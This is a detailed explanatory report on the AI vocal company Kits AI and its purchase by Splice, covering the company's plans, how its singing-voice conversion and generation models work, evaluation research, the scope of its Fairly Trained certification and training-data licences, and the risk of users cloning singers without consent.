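The company therefore charges mainly for audio downloads. Unused download minutes carry over to the next month, according to the same page. Kits AI's *Which plans do you offer* adds that existing subscribers keep their original terms. New subscribers get a worse deal on downloads than they did in 2024, when a $24.99 plan had no download limit. They get a better deal on custom voices, which were then limited to 12 even on the $59.99 plan.

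By late 2026, ten months after the sale, Kits was still a separate service, billed separately from Splice's own subscription. Toolradar checked the prices on 20 October and found the same four plans. In November, Kits AI's *Instant AI Voice Cloning* still directed musicians to sign up for a Kits account and see the plans in the Kits app.

### Why buy a vocal company?

Splice had yearly revenue of over $100 million and did not need Kits AI's income. If all 50,000 Kits AI customers in October 2024 had been paying for the cheapest plan, $9.99 a month, at the same time, they would have brought in about $6 million a year. Some paid more, but others may have already cancelled.

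Splice more likely bought Kits AI for its vocal tools, because vocals are the part of a song that a sample library serves worst. A drum loop can fit thousands of songs, but a sung phrase comes with words, a melody and a recognisable singer, and a producer who dislikes any one of these has to keep searching. Voice conversion lets the producer change the singer, and generative vocals let them choose the words. Splice similarly said the purchase would expand how musicians use vocals "as a core creative instrument", but the link to the limits of samples is an inference.

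By buying Kits AI, Splice got both its models and the people who knew how to make more of them. Splice could have tried to build the technology itself, since it already had machine-learning engineers and a large library that includes singing. But its engineers had mostly worked on finding and matching existing recordings, and generating a convincing voice is a different research problem. Gathering training data would also have taken time. Singers who sold Splice a few phrases for reuse may not have agreed to have a model trained on their voices, so Splice might have needed new contracts. Dhillon wrote in 2024 that Kits AI had put "massive amounts of time and energy" into finding and licensing its data.

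Splice can keep and prove its promise about its own training data more easily with a model it owns, which is probably the best argument for buying Kits AI rather than licensing a model. It also fits the emphasis both companies put on licensed data. A supplier decides what goes into the training data, and it can raise its prices or sell the same model to Splice's competitors. A licence would have been quicker and probably cheaper, though, and Splice is willing to use other companies' models. Four months after buying Kits AI, it made its agreement with ElevenLabs, which Srivastava told Music Business Worldwide "gives us access to powerful models".

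Splice may also have wanted the team more than the product. Technology companies often buy a small start-up mainly to hire its engineers, and Srivastava spoke of finding "a team". If so, Splice had less reason to keep Kits open, although a website that brings in a few million dollars a year costs little to keep running. Without knowing the price, it is hard to tell how much Splice paid for the people, the models or the customers.

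The sellers' motives are even less clear. Kits AI had venture investors, who normally expect a company to be sold or go public within several years. Its growth was slowing, and it had very few paying users. Splice could offer it about 600,000 subscribers who already paid for music software. This doesn't mean Kits AI was in trouble, and neither company has suggested that it was.

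## How does Kits AI change or generate a singing voice?

Singing voice conversion puts one person's performance into another person's voice. Kits AI's text-to-singing model reuses several parts of the conversion system, so understanding conversion first makes that model easier to follow.

### Content, pitch and timbre

Software can separate three kinds of information in a sung phrase. The content is the sequence and timing of the vowels and consonants. The pitch is how high or low the voice is at each moment. The timbre is the quality that makes two singers sound different when they sing the same word on the same note.

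Most leading conversion systems separate a voice in this way, as Geng, Chen and colleagues explain in *Poly-SVC* (2026), and Herus (2024), in *Introducing Zero-Shot Singing Voice Conversion*, describes the same division in Kits AI's own work. The software keeps the content and the pitch, replaces the timbre, and builds new audio from the result:

output = G(content, pitch, singer)

- **Content** comes from an encoder, a neural network that cuts the recording into very short frames and describes the sound in each one with a list of numbers. Ideally an "ah" gets the same numbers whoever sings it.
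- **Pitch** is a curve of the fundamental frequency, which is how many times a second the singer's vocal folds open and close, in hertz (Hz). The curve holds the slides between notes and the wobble of vibrato as well as the notes themselves.
- **Singer** is a description of the target voice. It can be built into a model trained on that one person, or it can be a list of numbers computed from a short clip.
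- **G** is the decoder. It usually works in two stages, first producing a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and then turning that map into an audible wave with a component called a vocoder.

Developers take one recording apart and train G to rebuild it from three inputs that all come from the same person. They therefore do not need two people singing the same song in the same way to train such a system. To convert a voice, they supply somebody else's singer description instead.

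The separation is never perfect, so the content numbers usually retain some trace of the original singer. If G learns to rely on that trace, the output sounds like a blend of two people. Geng and colleagues reduce the problem with a "timbre shifter", which changes the recording into another voice before the encoder processes it, so the trace no longer identifies the original singer. Without the shifter, listeners' ratings of how well the output matched the target singer fell from 3.78 to 3.66 out of 5.

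The pitch curve often has to move too. Suppose a man sings a phrase that starts at 220 Hz, the A below middle C, and the producer wants it in a woman's voice an octave higher. The software multiplies every point on the curve:

f' = f × 2^(n/12)

Here f is the original frequency, f' is the new one, and n is the number of semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys. An octave is 12 semitones, so raising a note by an octave multiplies its frequency by 2^(12/12) = 2, and 220 Hz becomes 440 Hz. If the phrase continues to 247 Hz and 277 Hz, those notes become 494 Hz and 554 Hz.

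The melody stays the same because musical intervals are ratios. Adding 220 Hz to each note would also take the first one to 440 Hz, but the second would land on 467 Hz, only one semitone higher instead of two, changing the tune. A whole octave is the usual choice because the notes keep their names and the vocal still fits the backing track. *YingMusic-SVC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moves the pitch curve up or down by 12 semitones whenever it converts between a male and a female voice.

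The converted vocal keeps the original singer's timing, slides and most of their expression. A flat, hesitant take will still sound flat and hesitant in a better voice, although Kits AI offers optional pitch correction during conversion.

### Kits Voice Conversion

Kits Voice Conversion (KVC) is Kits AI's system for voices that have their own trained model. The company's *Kits Voice Conversion (KVC)* describes it mainly by comparing it with Retrieval-based Voice Conversion (RVC), a popular free program. KVC has the same main parts as RVC and may have begun as a modified version of it, though the company doesn't say so.

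Training a voice model from scratch would take far more audio than most singers could record. Kits AI therefore starts with a pre-trained model, which has already learned how voices behave in general from recordings the company licensed from singers. It then trains the model further on one singer's recordings. Kits AI recommends 10 to 60 minutes of audio, with no effects and only one note at a time. This training takes from half an hour to several hours.

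The content of the recordings matters as much as their length. Kits AI's *What to include in your dataset* suggests about 20 minutes of confident singing in the style to be cloned, plus 10 minutes of low notes, high notes, isolated speech sounds and sibilants such as "s". It warns that the voice "can only accurately reproduce what it hears in your dataset", so a voice trained only on quiet verses is unlikely to produce a convincing shouted chorus. The guide also recommends recording everything in one session, because a different microphone or room changes the sound of the voice.

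The "retrieval" in RVC and KVC is a search through the target singer's recordings. *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors* (2023), a paper on speech, describes the simplest form of the method. For each frame of the source, the software finds the few frames of the target speaker whose numbers are closest and replaces the source frame with their average. An "ah" from the source speaker becomes an average of several of the target's "ah" sounds. This removes much of the leftover trace of the source speaker and brings in the target's pronunciation.

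Singing systems usually blend the two instead of replacing one with the other:

blended content = (1 − r) × source + r × retrieved

The retrieval strength, r, runs from 0 to 1. If r is fixed at a high value, words can come out wrong when they contain a sound the target never sang. For example, if the target's recordings contain no "zh", as in "vision", the closest match may be a "z" or a "sh". KVC varies r from frame to frame, drawing more on the target's recordings where the match is close. Kits AI says this improves pronunciation and likeness to the target, but has not published the rule it uses to set r.

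KVC also has its own pitch detector, Kits Hybrid Pitch. Pitch detection is a common source of errors because every sung note contains fainter frequencies at multiples of the main one. If a detector picks the 440 Hz component of a 220 Hz note, the converted voice jumps up an octave and back. Kits AI claims that its detector outperforms the widely used Crepe and RMVPE.

Much of the remaining work is ordinary audio engineering, though a producer would probably notice if it were missing. The company's software cuts training recordings into whole phrases so that no word is split, removes noise, and evens out the balance of low and high frequencies in both the training recordings and the audio a user wants to convert.

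### Is singing better training material than speech?

Kits AI's main technical claim is that its pre-trained weights were trained on singing, while the free ones were trained largely on speech. In *Kits Data Sourcing*, the company compares its weights with a set trained on VCTK, a dataset with about 41 hours of speech from 109 English speakers, and promises "fuller, clearer notes".

Training on singing is likely to give a model an advantage over training only on speech. People speak within a fairly narrow range of pitch and loudness, and they rarely hold a vowel for four seconds. Chen and colleagues point out that singing has much larger changes in volume and timbre than speech, and more energy in its high harmonics. The same singer can also sound quite different on a soft low note and a belted high one. A model trained only on speech has to extrapolate to these sounds, and ten minutes of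 recordings from one singer won't cover them all.

The published measurements are less decisive. *A Comparative Study of Voice Conversion Models with Large-Scale Speech and Singing* (Yamamoto, Yoneyama and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of the same model design, one trained on 120 hours of singing and the other on 630 hours of mostly speech, each then adapted to particular singers. A speech recogniser misread 16.5% of the words from the singing-trained version and 18.7% from the speech-trained one. The singing-trained version scored only slightly higher on a computed measure of likeness to the target (0.831 against 0.826, where 1 is a perfect match). In a second task, which used recordings of the target person speaking but not singing, the likeness scores were equal and the speech-trained version was slightly easier to understand.

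*DurIAN-SC* (2020), an older experiment, found almost no difference between training a model only on speech and training it only on singing. The speech-trained model scored 3.65 for naturalness and 3.71 for similarity, while the singing-trained model scored 3.70 and 3.61. Training on both gave the best results, and the added speech made the words clearer.

Singing data probably helps a company like Kits AI, whose customers upload singing and care about high, loud and sustained notes that a short test may not include. The company's audio comparisons can't show how much it helps, because its dataset differs from VCTK in cleanliness and manual editing as well as in containing singing, and any of these could account for a better clone. Kits AI also hasn't given the size of its dataset. Yamamoto and colleagues found that four hours of singing did worse than 630 hours of mostly speech, so a small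 singing collection would not be enough on its own.

### Instant Voice Cloning

KVC makes the user wait while it trains a new voice. Instant Voice Cloning, which Kits AI released on 23 April 2025, needs no training for a new singer, so the user can supply 15 to 30 seconds of singing and convert audio straight away. This method is called zero-shot voice cloning. Kits AI had shown the model behind it to test users in December 2024.

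The main addition is a singer encoder, which turns the reference clip into a singer embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice apart from the words and melody. Two clips of the same person should produce similar embeddings even if the songs are different. G was originally trained with the embeddings of many singers, so it can produce a reasonable imitation of a singer who wasn't in its training data. KVC builds the formula's "singer" into a separate model for each person, while Instant Voice Cloning uses one model for everyone and changes only the embedding.

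Herus also describes "phonemic retrieval", which searches for matching speech sounds, as KVC does. A singer embedding captures the general colour of a voice but may miss how the person pronounces a particular vowel. Retrieval helps preserve the target's accent, but it is hard to do this without "overcorrecting" and garbling the words. A short reference clip makes this harder because, if the search covers only that clip, many sounds will have no good match. ContentVec, an encoder that KVC uses, produces 50 frames per second of audio, so ten minutes of singing gives about 30,000 frames to search, while 30 seconds gives 1,500.

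Herus (2025), in *Instant Voice Cloning*, credits three changes for the quality of the released version:

- The company enlarged and cleaned its dataset of studio vocals.
- It added a diffusion transformer, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a spectrogram is left, guided by the content, pitch and singer embedding.
- It trained a new vocoder specifically on singing.

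The model cannot recover qualities of a voice that are missing from the clip. If the clip is thirty seconds of gentle singing, the model has little information about how the person sounds at full volume and has to fill the gap with what it learned from other people. A single fixed embedding is also limiting because real voices change with pitch, becoming brighter on high notes. Chen and colleagues let their embedding change with pitch to allow for this, but in their tests it brought only small gains in automatic ratings of audio quality. Kits AI has not said whether its embedding changes with pitch.

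Kits AI's *How is Instant Voice Cloning different from Professional Voice Cloning* says that instant clones are less similar to the target voice and "not ideal for high-fidelity works". It also says that a professional clone will "sound exactly like your dataset", but published research doesn't support a promise that strong.

### KGV1 and the Vocal Generator

KGV1 (Kits Generative Vocals 1.0) generates vocals without the human singing that voice conversion requires. Dhillon, Herus and Amatov introduced the model in *Introducing KGV1* on 18 February 2025, when it was about to enter a private test.

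KGV1 works in two steps. A diffusion transformer first turns the lyrics into a rough vocal, generating the melody, rhythm and delivery, which the words alone don't specify. Parts of KVC then process that vocal. In the formula's terms, they extract its content and pitch and use them to generate the vocal again in the chosen voice. *Apresentando KGV1* (2025), the Portuguese version of the announcement, shows the order in a diagram: lyrics, generated vocals, conversion and refinement, final audio.

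KGV1 reuses the content encoder, the retrieval of matching sounds and the pitch extraction. Dhillon and colleagues say these repair slurred words and unsteady notes, two common faults in generated singing. The user can also choose who sings, because the target voice is introduced only at the conversion stage. But if the first step drops a word or invents a dull melody, KVC will reproduce the flaw.

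The announcement includes six short sung lines but no listener scores, and it does not compare KGV1 with a named competitor. It also lists features the team wanted to add, including controlling the vocal with a backing track, a pitch curve, MIDI notes or a tempo. These controls matter to a producer who already has a song, because a vocal in the wrong key or at the wrong speed must be fixed before the producer can use it.

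Kits AI opened a simpler tool, the Vocal Generator, to all users on 4 August 2025. Kits AI's *Text-to-Voice Generator* (2025) describes it as "diffusion-based" without mentioning KGV1, but the tool most likely runs on that model or a successor. The user types up to 300 characters, picks a voice and gets three versions. According to Kits AI's help page, users can choose from more than 150 royalty-free voices and any they have cloned, and can adjust the length of the result and effects such as reverb.

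Three hundred characters is about 55 words, enough for a chorus or a short verse, though the company recommends using fewer. *Find Your Next Hit Hook*, a guide on Kits AI's website (Kearney, 2025), includes the example "Hold me like you mean it", which is 24 characters long. The three versions differ in melody, rhythm and emotional delivery, but Kits AI does not write the words.

The short limit suits a producer looking for a hook, who can listen to three attempts in under a minute, discard two and cut up the third like any other sample. The tool would be awkward for a whole song because each request produces new melodies, so the second verse may not resemble the first. Someone who already has a tune in mind will do better to hum it and convert the recording. They could also generate a vocal and move its notes one by one in Kits AI's pitch editor.

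### How good are the results?

Kits AI publishes audio examples, many of which compare the same phrase converted by RVC and by KVC. They let listeners hear what the company means by a harsh or unstable conversion, but they are weak evidence because the company chose the clips and settings and reports no ratings from listeners who didn't know which system they were hearing. There appears to be no independent listening test of any Kits AI model, so the best substitute is research on similar systems.

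The closest match to what Kits AI's customers do is the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge of 2023, in which 24 research teams converted one singer's voice into another's. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews that earlier contest. The best system of 2023 scored about 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, the same as real recordings. However, listeners accepted only about 65% of its clips as the target singer, compared with 80% of that singer's real recordings.

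In the 2025 challenge, teams instead had to change the singing style, for instance from plain to breathy, while keeping the singer the same. The organisers evaluated 33 systems, including real recordings and baselines, and collected 480 ratings for each one in listening tests. No Kits AI system was among them.

Five systems preserved the singer's identity so well that their ratings did not differ significantly from those of real recordings. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because no system had to imitate a different person, and listeners were poor at judging identity even in real recordings. *S²Voice* (2026), which describes one of the top entries, reports that in the harder task, where the system had no training recordings of the singer, listeners matched 59% of its clips to the singer, compared with only 60% of the real recordings.

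In that task, the same system scored 3.75 for naturalness and 70% for matching the requested style, compared with 4.10 and 78% for real singing. Across all systems, listeners recognised falsetto 48.8% of the time, vibrato 43.9%, slides 42.6% and breathy singing 37.3%. Violeta and colleagues suspect that styles which change from moment to moment are harder for a model to copy than falsetto, which has a fairly steady sound.

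Kits AI's voice conversion should handle vibrato and slides more easily, since it copies the pitch curve of a real performance. It is less certain to reproduce breathiness, because much of that is noise, which a pitch curve doesn't capture. The Vocal Generator has to invent all of these, so the weaknesses found in 2025 are more relevant to it. Researchers have since worked on those weaknesses. *Vibrato Expression Control for Singing Voice Conversion with Improving Independent Control* (2026) adds separate controls for the speed and depth of vibrato. *ProSing* (November 2026) changes a singer's technique while keeping the singer's identity, which its developers tested with 28 listeners.

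Zero-shot cloning still falls short on likeness to the target singer. Chen and colleagues had ten people rate 20 converted clips of singers who were absent from the models' training data. Seed-VC, a free system that uses a diffusion transformer like Instant Voice Cloning, scored 3.98 for naturalness but only 3.09 for similarity. Their own improved system scored 4.26 and 3.08, so it sounded more natural but no more like the target. These results agree with what Kits AI tells its users about instant clones.

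The largest measured failures come from the recording that goes in. A producer who wants to convert the vocal from a finished song first has to separate it from the instruments, and backing singers usually remain in the result. A standard pitch detector expects one note at a time. Given two, it may jump between them, and the converted voice goes off key. Geng and colleagues measured the effect with 12 listeners and 20 clips, half of them with a single melody and half with leftover harmonies. These were the naturalness ratings out of 5:

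| System | Single melody | Leftover harmonies |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 4.12 | 3.92 |
| so-vits-svc | 3.57 | 1.64 |
| DDSP-SVC | 3.83 | 2.98 |
| Seed-VC | 3.85 | 3.35 |
| Poly-SVC | 3.98 | 3.75 |

On their scale, a score below 3 meant pronounced distortion. Scores fell most for so-vits-svc, a free program from the same family as RVC that also needs training for each singer. Poly-SVC held up because it replaces the single pitch curve with a map of the energy at every semitone, which can represent several notes at once. Its developers ran the test and used only two target voices, so its lead over Seed-VC may be smaller in other tests. The general pattern is better supported because Chen and colleagues also found it. When they mixed backing vocals into the input, Seed-VC's naturalness fell from 3.98 to 2.93 and the share of misread characters rose from 10.9% to 17.3%.

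Automatic scores like that last one cost less than listening tests but are less reliable. In *ProSing*, a speech recogniser got 23.5% of the characters wrong when transcribing the original human singing. The automatic naturalness score that Yamamoto and colleagues used rated some converted vocals above the real recordings, probably because it was trained on speech. Violeta and colleagues compared many such measures with human ratings and found correlations of about 0.8 at best, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A company's chart of automatic scores is therefore a poor substitute for a blind listening test.

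Kits AI seems aware that harmonies cause problems. It asks for cloning recordings that contain one voice and no effects, and it warns that vocals extracted from songs often retain reverb, harmonies and traces of the instruments. Producers can avoid most of the problem by recording each vocal part separately, converting the parts one at a time and mixing them afterwards. Kits AI's harmony tool fits this approach because it builds extra parts from a single vocal and can give each a different voice.

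## What does Kits AI's Fairly Trained certification cover?

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI models trained with rights holders' permission, announced on 1 August 2024 that it had certified Kits AI's voice and instrument models. Kits AI introduced KGV1 and Instant Voice Cloning in 2025, and there is no public evidence that the certificate covers either.

### Who runs Fairly Trained?

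The composer Ed Newton-Rex launched Fairly Trained in January 2024. According to King's College London, he founded Jukedeck, one of the first AI music start-ups, in 2010, and ByteDance later bought it. He went on to lead the audio team at Stability AI, which became a Universal partner in 2025. He told Publishers Weekly that his team trained its music generator only on licensed music. But Stability AI argued that training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use, and he resigned in November 2023.

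People then asked Newton-Rex which companies did get permission. He said in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright* that a certificate was the easiest and quickest way to show this.

Universal Music Group publicly supported Fairly Trained's launch. Fairly Trained lists four advisers, including the composer Max Richter and Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers. Another adviser, Tom Gruber, co-founded LifeScore, one of the first nine companies Fairly Trained certified. His role creates at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

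### The Licensed Model rules

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* sets out the requirements. All of a model's training data must belong to one of four groups:

- data that someone with the necessary rights has supplied for training under a contract;
- data under an open licence "appropriate to the use-case";
- data in the public domain worldwide;
- data the developer fully owns.

The developer must also investigate the rights of whoever supplies the data, and keep records of what went into each training run.

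The same rules apply to any outside model the developer uses and to any model that generates synthetic training data. Otherwise, a developer could train on the output of a model that was trained on unlicensed songs. Universal and Sony accuse Suno of something very similar with its v6 models. If they are right, v6 would not qualify, even though Suno has licences for much of its other data.

Fairly Trained also refuses to certify models that rely on fair use, so a developer could win a US copyright case and still not qualify for the certificate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two rulings from June 2025. In one, the judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. In the other, the judge accepted fair use on the evidence before him but thought an author who proved market dilution might well win.

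### How does Fairly Trained check a company?

An applicant fills in a short online form and then sends a written submission. Fairly Trained reviews the submission, may ask for more information, and reassesses each certificate every year. Fees depend on revenue. A company with annual revenue below $100,000 pays $650 in its first year, and one with more than $10 million pays $6,500.

The questions cover the training data and the internal procedures that keep employees from using other data. Fairly Trained does not inspect the company's computers or compare the stated data with the files. "A lot of this is trust-based right now", Newton-Rex told Scientific American in early 2024, and the published process still includes only a written review.

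He considered this adequate because companies that train without permission are generally open about it. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because licensed data has become a selling point and companies have more reason to exaggerate how much of their data is licensed. Dan Holloway, news editor at the Alliance of Independent Authors, compared Fairly Trained with the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, but the council's scheme sends auditors to the forests.

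Fairly Trained reviewed Kits AI's own account of its data pipeline. Kits AI therefore overstates the certificate when it tells customers it means "every part of our data pipeline" has been vetted for fairness.

### Which of Kits AI's models are certified?

Kits AI has an individual model certification, which covers named models rather than everything the company offers. Newton-Rex told Scientific American that one reason to certify models separately is that a company's audio developers may seek licences while colleagues working on text do not.

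A single product can also contain several models. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* gives the example of an image generator with three models. Each may have been trained on different data, and one may come from another company. Since August 2024, a company with an individual certificate has had to tell users which parts of its system are certified and which are not.

Two companies received the certificate under the new terms. Jen, a music generator, received it for its audio diffusion models, and Kits AI received it for its voice and instrument models, including its "verified voice library". A verified voice is one that the singer personally submitted and Kits AI has checked for quality. The announcement does not mention the voices users upload for their own use.

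| Kits AI technology | Named in August 2024? | What Kits AI has said about its data and certification |
|---|---|---|
| Voice models and verified library | Yes | Licensed from singers; certified |
| Instrument models | Yes | Certified |
| Instant Voice Cloning, April 2025 | No | Licensed from singers; announcement does not mention the certificate |
| KGV1, February 2025 | No | Announcement mentions neither training data nor the certificate |

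The original certificate cannot have covered either 2025 model by name. Kits AI may have added them at an annual review, or Fairly Trained may regard Instant Voice Cloning as another "voice model", but the announcements contain no sign of either. Herus stressed that artists had licensed the studio recordings behind Instant Voice Cloning, so its announcement would have been a natural place to mention a certificate.

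Dhillon and colleagues built KGV1 partly from Kits Voice Conversion, which the 2024 certificate probably covered. Even if those parts are certified, KGV1's diffusion transformer needed its own training data, which Fairly Trained would have to assess separately.

Descriptions of the certificate became broader over time. Wieduwilt's *This AI lets you make money from voices & it's ethical too!* describes a badge dated 2024 that lists Kits AI's "AI Voice & AI Instrument models" as certified, which matches the announcement. The research page on Kits Voice Conversion describes Kits AI's "training data, data sourcing and data management practices" as certified. In January 2026, Splice applied the certificate to Kits AI's "vocal technology" as a whole, Music Business Worldwide reported.

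The two models Srivastava singled out when Splice bought Kits AI are the two with no evidence of certification. Her statement that their data was fully licensed may be true, but it is the company's own assurance. Kits AI could settle the question by making the disclosure required for individual certification. Its data-sourcing, research and help pages do not list any uncertified models.

### Is the certificate still in force?

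Kits AI's current certification status is uncertain. A certificate from August 2024 would have come up for review in August 2025 and again in August 2026, but neither Fairly Trained nor Kits AI appears to have announced a renewal. Kits AI still claimed the certificate on its website in November 2026.

A copy of Fairly Trained's list of certified models, stored on 13 December 2025, has 13 names and includes neither Kits AI nor Jen. The names are eight of the nine companies certified at the launch and the five certified in March 2024, so none are from the August 2024 announcement.

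One explanation is that the list leaves out individual model certificates, although its introduction says it covers "the companies and models that we've certified so far". Another is that Fairly Trained stopped adding names after March 2024, though it did remove the image company BRIA AI, which was certified at the launch. Kits AI and Jen may also have both let their certificates lapse, but the list alone is poor evidence for that.

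Fairly Trained's blog does not help either. In a copy from January 2026, the latest post was the August 2024 announcement. The blog had not reported a withdrawal of the certification, but it had not posted anything else for 17 months.

Cost is unlikely to have been an obstacle after the sale, since Splice's revenue of more than $100 million puts it in the top fee band, at $6,000 a year. A company must also tell Fairly Trained if its training practices change so much that it no longer qualifies, and it then loses the certificate. Fairly Trained again relies on the company to report accurately on itself.

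### Open datasets and outside models

Kits AI gives two different accounts of its training data. Its data-sourcing page says that its research "relies only on licensed training data sourced directly from artists". In April 2024, Kits AI (2024) also said that it trained its models only on vocals it had acquired full rights to, but it was then approaching "studio partners" as well as session singers.

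According to the help page, the models were also trained on "open-license datasets", two of which it names as Emilia-YODAS and VCTK. The page also lists two outside models: NVIDIA's Parakeet, which recognises speech, and Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, which rates audio quality. Kits AI gives the licence for all four as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY), which allows commercial use if the user credits the source.

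The two accounts cannot both be true of every Kits AI model. The first may describe only the models that convert singing, while the second covers everything the team has built. Kits AI does not say which models used the open data, but there are some clues.

Emilia-YODAS is transcribed speech, which can teach a model how written words sound. Its audio is sampled 24,000 times a second, so it contains no frequencies above 12,000 Hz and is a poor source for the bright, airy part of a studio vocal. NVIDIA says Parakeet transcribes song lyrics well, and a developer of a text-to-singing model needs lyrics matched to recordings. The open data and Parakeet were most likely used to develop KGV1 or its successor, the model behind the Vocal Generator.

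The University of Edinburgh published VCTK, the simpler of the two datasets, which speakers recorded in a studio. It may be on the help page only because Kits AI used it to train the inferior clones in its audio comparisons, but that would not explain why Emilia-YODAS is there too.

#### From YouTube to Emilia-YODAS

Emilia-YODAS began as YouTube videos. *YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searched YouTube for keywords from Wikipedia, using the site's filter to find videos with a Creative Commons licence. It then searched the channels those videos came from, since videos on one channel usually have similar licences. The program downloaded the audio automatically, yielding more than 500,000 hours of speech in over 100 languages.

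*Emilia* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that makes such recordings usable for training. It removes background music, separates the speakers, cuts the speech into clips of 3 to 30 seconds, transcribes them and discards the poor ones. In a test, it kept 258 of 667 hours of audio. Applying this process to a later version of YODAS produced Emilia-YODAS.

The enlarged dataset was described in January 2025, five months after Kits AI received its certificate, so Fairly Trained almost certainly did not consider Emilia-YODAS in the original review. If it has considered the dataset since, it must have done so at a renewal.

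#### Do open licences satisfy the rules?

On paper, CC BY data qualifies, because Fairly Trained accepts open licences and CC BY permits commercial use. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal analysis, concludes that Creative Commons works are expressly licensed for AI training unless another term of the licence restricts it. In *AI model traning*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, florent-martineau asked the dataset's makers about a paid text-to-speech service, and they replied that the Emilia-YODAS part alone should be fine for commercial use.

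The licences may not be genuine. *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024) points out that anyone can upload a television programme to YouTube and mark it as Creative Commons, but the licence is valid only if the uploader has the rights to the material. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, refers to "rampant license laundering on YouTube". It avoided the Creative Commons filter and used more than 2,000 channels chosen by hand. *YODAS* relied on the filter, and so does its successor, *YODAS v3* (2026), which has over a million hours.

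Fairly Trained requires "thorough checks" on the rights of the data's supplier. Kits AI could check the licence on Emilia-YODAS in a few minutes, but it could not realistically check the rights behind every video. It is unclear how much checking Fairly Trained expects. A strict reading of the requirement would rule out most large datasets taken from the internet, while a loose one would let a developer rely on a licence label chosen by strangers.

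YouTube's terms of service also restrict downloading without its permission, even when the uploader has chosen an open licence. Unlike the labels suing Suno over its YouTube downloads, the uploaders in YODAS had marked their videos as free to reuse. But other people in those videos, such as interviewees, may never have heard of the Creative Commons licence or agreed to help train a singing model.

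#### Models trained by other companies

An open licence on a model does not show that its developer had permission to use the training data. Fairly Trained's rule on outside models concerns that data, but Kits AI's help page gives only the licences for Parakeet and Audiobox Aesthetics and does not describe what they were trained on.

Some of the answer is public for Parakeet. *parakeet-tdt-0.6b-v2*, NVIDIA's description of the model, lists two training collections, Granary and NeMo ASR Set 3.0. *Granary* (2025) reports that the first combines three sets of Creative Commons speech, including YODAS, and that two of the three come from YouTube. Parakeet therefore shares some training data with Emilia-YODAS and has the same problem with doubtful licences.

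The transcripts in Emilia-YODAS were made by He and colleagues using Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of Whisper's training data. If Fairly Trained counts machine-made transcripts as synthetic data, Whisper would have to meet the same rules, and an applicant could not show that it does.

The research page on Kits Voice Conversion lists two more outside models that the help page omits, the content encoders ContentVec and Xeus. These matter more to the 2024 certificate than Emilia-YODAS does, because they are part of the voice conversion system. Fairly Trained may have reviewed the encoders and found no problem, or it may have certified only Kits AI's own models. The public announcement does not include this detail.

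### Is permission enough?

The case for the certificate is that customers cannot inspect training data themselves, and even a limited review by outsiders is better than a company's word. The certificate also distinguishes developers that seek licences from those that rely on fair use. SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen performers and recording artists, and the Authors Guild both support it. Mary Rasenberger, the Authors Guild's chief executive, said it gives AI companies an incentive to license their data.

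Fairly Trained has also shown that licensed training is possible in fields where many developers had dismissed the idea. Early in 2024, Newton-Rex said he knew of no large language model that could qualify. Two months later, his organisation certified one, KL3M, according to Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*.

One objection is that permission may come from a company rather than the person who made the work. Under the rules, a licence from a record label or an image library counts as consent, even if the performer or photographer doesn't know about it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* notes that some artists who supplied pictures to Adobe Stock did not realise their contracts let Adobe train its image generator on them. Session singers with old recording contracts could be in the same position.

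Fairly Trained replies that creators disagree about what consent should look like, and that it is not trying to settle that debate. It first wanted to reward companies that obtain licences at all. At the launch it promised that later certificates would address harder questions, such as whether creators should have to opt in or merely be able to opt out. In October 2026 it still offered only the Licensed Model certificate on its website, where it said that more would follow.

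This objection is weaker against Kits AI's singing data. The company says that much of this data comes directly from the singers, and that singers in its royalty-free library can withdraw at any time.

Fairly Trained's rules do not require developers to pay singers, so Radio Facts' *Splice Acquires Kits AI for Enhanced Vocal Tools* was wrong to report that certification ensures "fair compensation". A developer could pay a singer $10 for an hour of recordings, or nothing, and still qualify if the contract was valid. Kits AI says that it does pay its singers.

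Fairly Trained argues that pay follows from consent, because once a developer has to ask, the rights holder can demand money, credit or anything else. That works well for Universal, which can refuse and sue. A session singer who needs the work has much less bargaining power and may accept a small fee because somebody else will. Open licences involve no negotiation, so someone who put a CC BY licence on a video years ago gave up the chance to ask for payment, probably without thinking of AI.

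## Can Kits AI be used to clone a singer who has not agreed?

Kits AI forbids users to clone a singer without the singer's consent, but its published instructions for making a clone include no step that would prevent it. A user uploads a recording, names the voice and starts using it. The company checks who a singer is only when someone submits a voice to its public library.

### Whose voice does the user upload?

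The voices in Kits AI's own library raise the fewest problems, because the company paid for the recordings under contract. A producer who converts a vocal to one of these voices has that singer's permission. Kits AI also requires the producer to have full rights to the original vocal.

Users who clone their own voices obviously agree to it. A singer with a record contract may still need the label's consent.

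A user can clone a singer who has not agreed by uploading a recording of their voice to Kits AI. Many clones of other people's voices are legitimate, such as those producers use while a singer is on tour. But the software processes a recording the same way whether the singer sent it to the producer or the producer took it from a hit song.

A model trained entirely on licensed data can still produce an unlicensed imitation of a singer, because the particular voice comes from the user's file. Kits AI's assurances about training data cover only models "created by the Kits.AI team", not the ones users train.

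User-made voices soon far outnumbered the licensed ones. ROSTR put their number at 750,000 by September 2024, up from 80,000 in August 2023, an increase of roughly 50,000 a month. Neither figure separates users' own voices from other people's, and many of the clones were probably tests or duplicates. Even if only 1% copied a singer who had not agreed, that would be 7,500 clones.

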